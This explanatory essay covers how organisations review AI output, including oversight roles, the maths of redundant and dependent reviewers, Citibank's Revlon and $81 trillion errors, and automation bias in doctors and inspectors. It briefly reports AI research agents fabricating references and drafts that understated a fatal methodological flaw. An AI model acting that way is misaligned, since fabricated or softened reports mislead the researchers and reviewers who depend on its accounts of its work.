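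Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports, citing the Financial Times, that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the pattern of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. This detail fits less well with Amazon's account.

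The sign-off rule therefore remains unconfirmed. More detail is available about a second measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 systems that directly affect customers. NDTV reports that engineers must have two people review any change to these systems and must record the change in an approval tool. This rule is based on what a change could damage, regardless of the author's rank. It may also be compatible with Amazon's denial, since it doesn't single out engineers who use AI.

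Senior sign-off probably would not have prevented these outages. A senior engineer would have caught the wiki error only if she knew the page was out of date, and a junior engineer who worked on that system every day might have been more likely to know. In the March 5 outage, according to the internal documents, someone deployed a change without formal approval, and requiring a more senior approver doesn't help if engineers can skip approval.

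Senior sign-off would also take a lot of expensive time. Reviewing 50 AI-assisted changes a day at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours. Amazon has confirmed a rule that avoids this problem in its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Stack reports that after an outage in December 2025, the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, though it didn't specify who counts as a peer.

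### Dividing the work of oversight

No single person has to meet every need of an oversight system. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three roles:

- Real-time overseers check individual outputs and can stop or change them. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report is one example.
- Systemic overseers look for patterns across many outputs and change the system or the way people use it. They might notice that a model's accuracy is falling and retrain it.
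- Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts, such as the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems.

In the covenant example, the real-time reviewer corrects one summary. The systemic overseer notices that 30 summaries corrected this month had the same cause and has an engineer make the system read amendments. The overseer needs data and technical knowledge more than expertise in lending. Until the fix is ready, she can warn the reviewers, who lacked this knowledge of how the system fails.

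One person can fill several roles, but dividing a role between people can make it unclear who is responsible. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the work to the other.

An organisation must also decide at which points in a long task to use its experts. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this in social science with an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Given a dataset, the system produced a complete study, including the research question, the statistics and a draft paper. One version worked without human decisions and wrote its own statistical code. In the other, fixed programs handled the data and statistics, and a human researcher made three decisions.

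The researcher chose the research question, judged whether the proposed method could support a causal claim, and then decided whether the study was fit to publish. She had to make the first two decisions before seeing the final estimates, so an exciting result couldn't influence them.

Zhu and colleagues ran each version 100 times, across four datasets. Three experts rated every run without being told which version had produced it. They found at least one critical failure in 72% of the runs without human decisions and in 16% of those with them. Fabricated references or facts were the main failure in 21 of the runs without human decisions and three of those with them.

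The versions also differed in who wrote the code, so the researchers did 80 more runs to separate the two effects. The table shows the share of runs with a failure.

| | Three human decisions | No human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Human decisions reduced failures in both rows, and fixed programs reduced them in both columns. Each cell had only 20 runs, so the difference between 20% and 35% is three runs, and the size of each effect is uncertain.

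The 16% figure also makes the supervised version look better than it was, because a run didn't count as a failure if the researcher refused to publish the study. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 supervised runs lacked a credible method, yet only 16 counted as failures, presumably because the researcher had refused approval in most of the others. Without supervision, 69 runs lacked a credible method. So supervision roughly halved that number, and much of the remaining improvement probably came from stopping bad studies before publication. Refusals are valuable, but they don't produce a usable study. An expert who read a record that ended in a refusal could also have guessed which version it came from.

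One rejected paper shows how statistical tests and human review complement each other. The AI proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, using city residents as the comparison group. A fixed statistical test showed that the two groups were already following different trends before the scheme began, so the comparison couldn't isolate its effect. The AI's early drafts understated this problem. The researcher knew enough to see that it was fatal, and had the authority to stop the paper and did so.

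The benefit was largest for a population register from Qing-dynasty China, which barely appears in the medical research database PubMed. Failures fell from 88% to 16% for that dataset, and from 64–72% to 12–20% for the others. Expert review may therefore be most valuable on material that the AI has seldom seen, although four datasets are too few to establish this. The study also didn't record how long the researcher spent on each decision or test whether another researcher would have decided differently.

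### When the AI is better than its reviewer

The examples so far have assumed that a good enough reviewer would know the right answer, but in some fields that is no longer a safe assumption. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts who supplied the solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with access to the web and programming tools, answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of under $3 each.

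The researchers had first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. In a company, false alarms like these could lead reviewers to overwrite correct work.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if the organisation rechecks the cases where they disagree. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time and the reviewer, working independently, is right 90% of the time, and that their errors are unrelated and they never make the same mistake. In 1,000 cases they disagree 118 times. The AI is right in 98 of these, the reviewer in 18 and neither in two. If the organisation always accepts the reviewer's answer, accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, and if it always accepts the AI's, accuracy stays at 98%. But if a careful second look at the 118 cases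 always identifies the right answer when one of them has it, accuracy rises to 99.8%.

This method can't find errors that the model and the expert both make. Chandra and colleagues discovered the experts' mistakes because the model's answers differed from theirs. If the model had made the same mistake as an expert, the researchers would have marked its answer correct.

The second look needs a way to settle the question other than seniority. The most rigorous option is formal proof checking. Someone writes the claim and its proof in a precise language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. OpenAI released a formal proof with its AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A mathematician can trust a proof that passes the check without being better than the AI, but she still has to confirm that the formal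 statement means what she thinks it means.

The same applies to software. A proof can establish that a program always calculates interest as its specification requires. But if the specification divides the yearly rate by 360 days and the loan contract divides it by 365, a customer who borrows $100,000 at 6% pays about $83 a year too much, even though the proof is valid. The reviewer therefore needs to compare the specification with the contract, which takes much less work than reading the code.

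Tests are easier to write than proofs, but they cover only the cases that someone chose or that were generated at random. If a bug affects one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 1% chance of finding it. Automated reasoning can rule out whole classes of error without trying each input. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS system that combines AI with automated reasoning to find and fix bugs in open-source software, including rare ones that the most advanced AI models miss. Brooker is an AWS engineer, so this is the company's account of its own product.

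For most office work, the practical way to review is to compare the output with its sources. If an AI summary cites a clause for each statement, a reviewer can check the clause without being a better lawyer than the AI. An assistant with a library catalogue could have caught many of the fabricated references in the social-science runs. Comparison works less well for omissions, because a summary that leaves out an amendment may cite everything it includes correctly. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the documents and check what is missing from the summary.

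None of these methods can settle whether a bank should lend to a promising company with little history. The bank may not know the answer for years, and it never learns what would have happened to the applicants it refused. But it can record disagreements between the AI and its reviewers and see who turned out to be right about the loans it made. If the AI was usually right, the bank should stop letting reviewers overrule it without a documented reason. Chandra and colleagues still see a need for human experts to choose which questions to pursue, because current agents seem to lack physicists' sense of which problems are interesting. They acknowledge that this view rests on experience and conversations they can't quantify.

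### Loss of skill

A reviewer's detection rate may also fall because she uses AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and a 2025 study compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors were all experienced, so inadequate training doesn't explain the fall. But the study didn't assign anyone at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of it.

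A randomised trial in programming tested how AI affects learning a skill, rather than losing one. The AI company Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing faults, the skill a code reviewer needs most. The assisted group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

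People may not learn to review well by reviewing alone. Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who first prepared basic audit work themselves later caught more seeded mechanical errors than those who only reviewed. AI tends to take over this kind of preparation. Chandra and colleagues describe a similar loss in physics, where some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers. The team now considers such problems suitable for beginners only if everyone understands that the purpose is practice.

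An organisation can apply the same idea by having reviewers do some of the work without AI. Suppose a bank produces 200 covenant summaries a month and has people write ten of them from scratch, at an extra cost of $400 each, or $4,000 a month. If this practice keeps the detection rate from falling from 70% to 60%, it saves about $8,000 a month, using the earlier figures of a 2% error rate and a $20,000 loss. Nobody has measured how much practice is enough, so the bank would have to track its reviewers' detection rates and adjust the number of summaries they write.

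## What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If the first catches 70% of errors, 30% remain. A second reviewer with the same detection rate who works independently catches 70% of those, or 21% of the original errors, so the pair catches 91%. A third catches 70% of the remaining 9%, which brings the total to 97.3%. In general, n independent reviewers who each have detection rate d catch 1 − (1 − d)^n of the errors, so each added reviewer costs the same but catches fewer new errors than the one before.

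In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) works through the same figures and warns that people who check the same work are rarely completely independent. Even if two reviewers work in different buildings, use the source documents and never see each other's answers, they can miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

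Suppose half the errors in a set of files are easy and half are hard, and any reviewer has a 95% chance of catching each easy error and a 45% chance of catching each hard one. Each reviewer catches 70% overall. Two reviewers will both miss 0.25% of the easy errors (0.05²) and 30.25% of the hard ones (0.55²), so the pair catches about 85%, rather than the 91% they would catch if every error had a 70% chance of being caught by each reviewer. In the extreme case, every reviewer catches the same 70% of errors, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

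Reviewers can also affect each other, for instance through social loafing.

### The dependence formulas

Nuclear engineers have long needed to estimate how likely one operator is to notice another's mistake, because a power station's safety can depend on it. Their standard method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980; final edition 1983). THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a second action fails when the first has failed.

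In the table, N is the second reviewer's normal chance of missing an error, and the last two columns use N = 0.3.

| Dependence | Chance that the second reviewer misses what the first missed | Result | Errors the pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 30% | 91% |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 40% | 88% |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 70% |

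Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are versions of one formula:

a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. It is as if the second reviewer repeated the first one's miss in a share a of cases and worked independently in the rest. She therefore catches (1 − a) × d of the errors the first reviewer missed. In the example with easy and hard errors, a is about 30%, between moderate (14.3%) and high (50%), even though the reviewers had no contact.

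The formula is reasonable, but the five values of a are guesses. Swain and Guttmann assigned them without a documented technical basis, according to Yang and Park, and recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate *a* from data. Students started up a simulated nuclear reactor, and the researchers counted how often a student who failed at one action also failed at a later one. For the eight pairs of actions they list, *a* ranges from 20% to 100%. In both pairs with 100%, the two actions were of the same type and in the same area of the screen. In a statistical model of the results, *a* was 26 percentage points lower when the actions were in different areas of the screen.

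These estimates are very rough because each depends on only one or two students who failed at both actions. The researchers also took the normal failure rate, 0.1%, from another method. If the actions were harder than that rate implies, some of the apparent dependence is due to difficulty. The same student also performed both actions, which is different from one person checking another's work.

A bank would do better to estimate *a* from its own reviewers. If the second reviewer normally misses 30% of errors but misses 15 of the 30 errors that the first reviewer missed, then *a* = (0.5 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 29%. The bank can do this only with errors it learned about outside the review, because the review records don't include errors that both reviewers missed.

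### When a second review is worth its cost

The payment in the first risk table had a 0.1% chance of a $1,000,000 error, so its expected loss before review was $1,000. Each review cost $150. The first reviewer catches 70% of errors, which saves $700 and leaves an expected loss of $300. The second reviewer can only reduce that $300, and she saves

$300 × 0.7 × (1 − a) = $210 × (1 − a)

A second reviewer costs $150. If she is independent of the first, she saves $210, and under moderate dependence she saves $180, so she is worth using in both cases. Under high dependence she saves $105, and the bank loses $45 each time it uses her. The break-even point is a dependence of about 29%. A third reviewer isn't worth $150 even if all three are independent, because only $90 of expected loss remains after the first two and she would save $63 of it.

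With this error rate and cost, an independent second reviewer is worth her cost on payments above about $714,000, and a highly dependent one on payments above about $1.43 million. For covenant summaries, with a 2% error rate and a $60 review, the thresholds are potential losses of about $14,300 and $28,600. The earlier tier table used a single boundary of $250,000 for two approvals. That looks too low for these payments, unless the bank is also guarding against theft, and too high for these summaries, if it has reviewers to spare.

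Dependence also affects who the second reviewer should be. In the earlier example of 100 errors in credit files, the senior credit officer was the best first reviewer, preventing $1,142,000 of losses. Suppose the bank now adds either the junior analyst or a second credit officer with the same detection rates as the first. If everyone's misses are independent within each type of error, the analyst prevents a further $189,800 of losses and the second officer $337,300. The analyst catches slightly more errors, but those errors would have cost the bank less.

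However, the two credit officers probably learned the job the same way and may read files in the same order. If their dependence is high, the second officer's contribution halves to about $168,700, and the analyst, who also costs less, becomes the better choice if she remains independent. A bank that picks its two best reviewers without checking whether they miss the same things could easily choose the wrong pair.

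### Citibank's Revlon payment

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that sent out about $894 million by mistake. The US appeals court ruling *In re Citibank* (Second Circuit, 2022) repeats the trial judge's findings almost word for word, and those findings show in unusual detail how several reviewers can miss the same error.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which meant collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Some of the lenders were exchanging their part of the loan for a new one, and for convenience Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the $7.8 million in interest they had earned so far. The principal of about $894 million wasn't due for another three years and was supposed to stay in the bank.

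Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, made this awkward. The easiest and perhaps only way to carry out the transaction was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire loan. Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money from leaving the bank. Unless they did this correctly, Flexcube would send the principal to the lenders.

Citibank used what it called a six-eye procedure, in which a maker and a checker handled the payment before an approver gave the final authorisation. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, a contractor in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting one field to the wash account would keep the principal in the bank, but the manual required them to set three. A warning screen appeared before the payment went out, but it didn't show the amount. Since the staff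 expected the interest to leave the bank, the warning gave them little reason to stop.

The principal went out along with the interest, and staff discovered the error the next morning when they reconciled the accounts. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. A trial judge ruled in 2021 that they could keep it, but the appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022 (Hill, 2022, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*).

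If the checker and approver had each caught 70% of errors independently, together they would have had a 91% chance of stopping the payment. But their chance of catching this error was close to zero as long as they both relied on the same wrong rule about the software. A fourth person who had learned that rule would probably have approved the payment too.

The approver was more senior than the other two and worked for a different employer on a different continent. Such separation helps prevent fraud by making collusion harder, but it didn't help here because all three had the same misunderstanding. A bank that wants independent reviewers should consider what they know and what they see on the screen, as well as the organisation chart.

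Someone could have caught the error without understanding the fields. Revlon had sent Citibank the money for the interest just before staff began processing the payment. Anyone who compared that money with the pending payment would have seen that $7.8 million had come in and roughly $900 million was about to go out.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) relays the Financial Times's account of internal documents. A payments employee missed the error. According to Fortune (2025), so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the credit appeared, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later.

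The check before processing did not catch the $81 trillion error, and it is unclear why the first two people missed it. Seeing that the amount was wrong took no expertise, because it was more than one and a half times the combined value of all the companies in the S&P 500 stock index. They may not have read the amount, or the screen may have made it easy to overlook.

Citigroup told Fortune that a payment of this size could never have gone through. The entry was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts, and the company said other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That is probably right, so the possible loss was far below $81 trillion. But similar mistakes weren't rare. Lake cites an internal report of ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but gets the money back.

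The Washington Times (2025) reports that in another of Citigroup's near misses, an employee pasted an account number into the dollar amount field, and the bank found the mistake the next business day. A simple program could catch that error every time by refusing any amount that matches the account number.

### A different kind of check

Reconciliation means comparing two records that should agree, such as the balance in a ledger and the balance that the day's payments imply. A reconciler doesn't repeat the checker's work. A checker who misunderstands the wash account will approve the wrong settings however carefully she reads them, but she can still notice that $894 million is missing from the bank. A reconciler's misses therefore depend much less on the first checker's misses than a second checker's would.

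Reconciliation has two serious limits. It usually happens after the money has moved, so it can only reduce the loss. It also finds only errors that make the records disagree. If a clerk sends the right amount to the wrong customer, the bank's totals still balance.

Even so, it can be better value than a second reviewer. Suppose reconciling a payment costs $20 and finds 90% of the errors that got past the first reviewer, and the bank then recovers 45% of the money, which is about the share that Revlon's lenders returned without a court fight. This saves about $122 of the remaining $300. The highly dependent second reviewer saved $105 and cost $150. (The $20 and the 90% are invented, and a bank should use its own figures.)

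The same reasoning applies to AI work. If two people read the same fluent AI summary, neither sees what the AI left out. The table gives examples of other checks an organisation could assign to the second reviewer instead.

| AI output | Repeating the first check | A different kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A second person compares the form with the instruction | Software compares the total going out with the total that came in for it |
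| Covenant summary | A second person compares the summary with the main agreement | A clerk lists every amendment in the folder and looks for each one in the summary |
| Figures from a company's accounts | A second analyst rereads the figures | A program tests whether assets equal liabilities plus equity |
| Email template | A second person proofreads it | The bank sends it to 50 customers and reads the replies before sending the rest |

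Several of these checks are inexpensive because software or a non-expert can do them. They are also narrow. For example, the accounting test can't detect two figures that are wrong by the same amount on opposite sides of the balance sheet. These checks therefore work best alongside one careful reviewer who reads the whole output.

### A second AI as the reviewer

If a second AI reviewer runs on the same model as the first, it is likely to share many of the first one's errors. Many organisations will still be tempted to use one because it is fast and costs very little.

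Yorke's experiment with questions to the British Prime Minister gives a rough idea of how many errors configurations of the same model share. Eight configurations of GPT-4o each disagreed with the human coders on about 30% of 1,200 questions. If their errors had been independent, all eight would have been expected to be wrong on about 0.08 questions (1,200 × 0.3^8). In fact, all eight gave the same apparently wrong label on 191.

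The default configuration made about 365 apparent errors, so each of the others repeated at least 52% of them. This puts the dependence at roughly 30% or more, which is above the break-even point for a $150 review of the payment. The debatable human labels make the overlap look larger than it was. The configurations also labelled each question from scratch instead of reviewing each other's answers, and GPT-4o is an old model. Even with these caveats, the gap between 0.08 and 191 is far too large for the errors to be independent.

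The AI check may still be worth running because it costs far less than $150. At ten cents, a highly dependent check that saves $105 per payment is well worth running, provided it doesn't raise so many false alarms that people spend their day dealing with them. The danger is that the bank counts it as a full second reviewer and removes a person because of the 91% figure.

Using a model from another company should reduce the dependence, though it won't help if both systems receive the same incomplete material. In the covenant example, any other model that read only the main agreement would also miss the amendment, however good it was. Giving the second model the whole folder is probably more useful than buying a better model.

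A shared prompt can create the same problem. If an engineer tells both systems that Revlon-style payments need only one field set to the wash account, the second will approve the first one's mistake, just as the human checker did. A reviewing system should get its rules from the manual and its data from the original source, not from the system it reviews.

### Whether more reviewers can reduce safety

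The worst outcome discussed so far is that a second reviewer wastes money. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) argued that adding people can also make things worse. He was writing about nuclear sites in the United States, where the instinctive response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 was to hire more guards. He warned that this could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce, in three ways.

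The first is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats every component at once. An extra engine gives an aircraft a spare, but it could also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. An extra guard might be working for terrorists. In a bank, each added approver is another person who could steal or have their password stolen.

The second is social shirking, also called social loafing. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, but one crash can't show that, because nobody knows what a smaller team would have found.

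The third is overcompensation, or taking more risks because a safeguard exists. A maker who knows that two people will check her work may prepare it less carefully. One reviewer misses 30% of the maker's errors, and two highly dependent reviewers together miss 19.5%, so a 54% rise in the maker's error rate would cancel the benefit of the second reviewer. With two independent reviewers, the error rate would have to more than triple. An AI maker doesn't relax because someone is checking its work, but its managers might give it larger payments to handle because of the checks.

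A fourth problem, Norman writes, is that dedicated workers get around safeguards that slow them down. If a second signature takes two days, for instance, a loan officer with an impatient customer may split the payment to avoid needing the signature.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a guard force. In the simulation, common-mode error made security fall as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone didn't make security fall. But Ghaffarzadegan assumed that the risk of infiltration rises once there are more guards than managers can supervise. The simulation therefore shows that Sagan's argument is coherent, but not how often real organisations reach that point.

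The best reply is Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). Bunn accepts that guards affect each other but points out that Sagan's result depends on how one models the loss of effort. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with models in which each additional guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if they otherwise act independently.

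| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In the first model, six guards are useless. In the second, the benefit levels off at four or five guards and then falls slightly, and in the third it barely levels off. Bunn finds the multiplying models more plausible, because many sites employ large guard forces and the people who run those sites evidently don't think effectiveness collapses after a handful of guards.

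The second row matters most for review, and in it two guards do better than one in every model. Sagan's warning applies much more strongly to a fifth reviewer than to a second. If each reviewer catches 70% of errors alone, sharing the work would have to lower each one's rate below about 45% before an otherwise independent pair did worse than a single person. However, on the $1,000 payment, the second reviewer stops being worth $150 after a much smaller drop, to about 61%.

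Bunn also answers the point about insiders. More guards mean more potential traitors, but they also make dual control possible. Adding guards or approvers is dangerous mainly when each of them can act alone. Suppose ten employees at a bank can release payments, and each has a 0.1% chance of becoming a thief in a given year. If any of them can release a payment alone, the chance of at least one thief among them is about 1%. If every payment needs two of them, a theft takes two thieves, and the chance of that is about 0.0045%, assuming they become thieves independently.

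Some of Bunn's concerns apply to review more directly than Sagan's do. He notes that sites in a hurry to put more guards on duty may make the existing ones work longer hours, which leaves them tired. Similarly, a bank that requires two approvals without hiring more reviewers doubles the number of checks its reviewers have to do. If they then spend half as long on each check, the work gets two quick reviews instead of a careful one.

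The right number of reviewers for a given office depends on how much effort people there lose when someone else is also checking, so none of this can settle it. Bunn recommends measuring that loss, as nuclear sites do when they stage mock attacks to see whether the guards stop them. In Cymek's laboratory experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone, even when the second inspector searched for less time. But in the March 2026 nursing trial, double-checking clearly helped only the experienced nurses.

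## Rubber-stamping and deference

Rubber-stamping means approving work without examining it closely enough to find an error. A reviewer may do this because she expects a colleague to catch any mistakes, because she trusts the machine that did the work, or because her employer rewards her for speed. Each cause leaves the same record, a prompt approval, but needs a different remedy. A bank can stop a second reviewer from copying the first reviewer's answer by hiding it from her, but she will still skim the files if she has to clear 120 a day.

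### Relying on the other reviewer

Much of the evidence on shared checking comes from laboratory experiments at the Technical University of Berlin. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an early one, in which 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. Everyone had two tasks of their own, ordering chemicals and changing coolant, and also had to check an automated system's diagnoses against the raw readings, for example by looking up the temperature of a chamber that the system had called too hot. Some were solely responsible for these checks. Others believed that a partner was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

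Out of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, the two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. But the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real gain of that size.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so there were no errors to miss. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) included failures and varied whether people sharing the task expected individual feedback or only a team evaluation. Those who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals. People seem to have made less effort when nobody would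 know what each of them had contributed, not simply because they had a partner.

In both experiments the partners worked at the same time, whereas a bank's checker usually starts after the maker has finished. Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested people who worked one after the other on a quality-control task, again alongside other duties. When second checkers couldn't see the first checker's ratings, people in both positions worked as hard as those who worked alone. Second checkers who could see the ratings of a highly reliable first checker checked substantially less and missed more defects. They didn't put the saved effort into their other duties. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions.

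Cymek then removed the other duties. In her 2024 experiments, people searched simulated mammograms for the letter E among similar-looking Fs. They had to move a small window over each blurred image to sharpen it, which let her record how long they searched and how much of the image they uncovered. In one experiment, second inspectors didn't see the first inspector's marks. In the other, they saw marks that were correct for the first three-quarters of the session. The marks then stopped, as if a reliable colleague had become distracted, leaving nine targets unmarked. The table shows the share of targets that people found. For the experiment with visible marks, it covers only the last quarter.

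| Inspector | Marks hidden | Marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 40% | 36% |
| First of two | 50% | 44% |
| Second of two | 46% | 34% |
| Pair combined | 71% | 67% |

Second inspectors who saw the first inspector's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. First inspectors may have tried harder because they knew a colleague would see their marks, although the difference between them and people working alone narrowly missed significance.

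These results differ on how much a second person adds. Pairs did not measurably outperform individuals in 2018, but in 2024 they found almost twice as many targets. Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference, because people with several duties have more reason to save effort on the one they share, and the 2024 inspectors had only one duty.

Another likely reason is how well people do alone. Suppose each partner finds 25% fewer errors than she would alone, and their misses are independent. The pair then finds fewer errors than one person working alone only if that person would find more than 89% of them. In the image search, people alone found about 40%, so a pair would still find 51%. In the 2016 plant experiment, people alone checked 78% of the diagnoses, so a pair would check about 83%, a gain too small for an experiment of that size to detect reliably. A second reviewer is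 therefore most useful where one reviewer misses a lot.

The first reviewer's reliability also matters. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997) studied people who checked documents for errors. According to Cymek, second checkers spent less time and missed more errors when the first checker was highly reliable, but not when the first was less reliable. For AI review, this suggests that reviewers will put in less effort as the AI gets better.

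### Double-checking on hospital wards

Participants in these experiments were mostly students, who worked for about an hour with no career at stake. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) reports a study in which observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers distinguished independent checks from primed checks, in which the second nurse has already seen or heard something from the first that could influence her.

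Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed some form of double check for 93.5% of these, so an audit of signatures would have shown high compliance. But 3,296 of the checks were primed and only 36, or 1.0%, were independent.

The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison is also limited because only 231 of these doses had no check or an incomplete one, and nurses may have skipped the check for doses they considered safe. The study is good evidence that nurses rarely check independently, but these limitations make it weaker evidence that primed checks are useless.

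When the policy left the choice to nurses, they double-checked 26% of doses, and the odds of an error on those doses were 29% lower. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives her colleague something to look for. She may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't separate these explanations. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses checked.

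Reviews of the wider literature are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covered 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. The March 2026 simulation trial has since added better evidence that independent checks help, at least for experienced nurses. However, nurses in that trial were told to check independently, and hardly anyone on these wards did.

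In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and looked at why nurses skip double checks. The reasons reported were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the drug isn't risky enough to need a second check. They also mention that junior nurses may hesitate to question a dose that a senior has prepared. Reminders, training and barcode systems that record each check seemed to improve adherence, but only four of the studies tested any remedy, and their results were inconsistent. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks in higher-risk situations and providing the staff and space to do them properly. For a bank, this would mean fewer second reviews, with enough time for each.

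### Relying on the machine

A robot can have the same effect as a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students inspect pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half saw marks they believed an industrial robot had made. The marks were correct until the last quarter of the session, when the robot missed five defects. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and took their time, so the students who trusted the robot seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them. A manager who checked only that reviewers had opened every page would not have seen the difference.

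Among professionals, the most direct tests involve doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

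Physicians given sound AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the average gap across all six cases was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the sound recommendations worked equally well for both groups, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

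The trial provides only limited evidence about deference because it had no group without AI. Physicians who received wrong advice also lacked the correct advice that the others received, so some of the gap may reflect lost help. The robot experiment doesn't have this problem, because its comparison group worked unaided and still found more of the missed defects.

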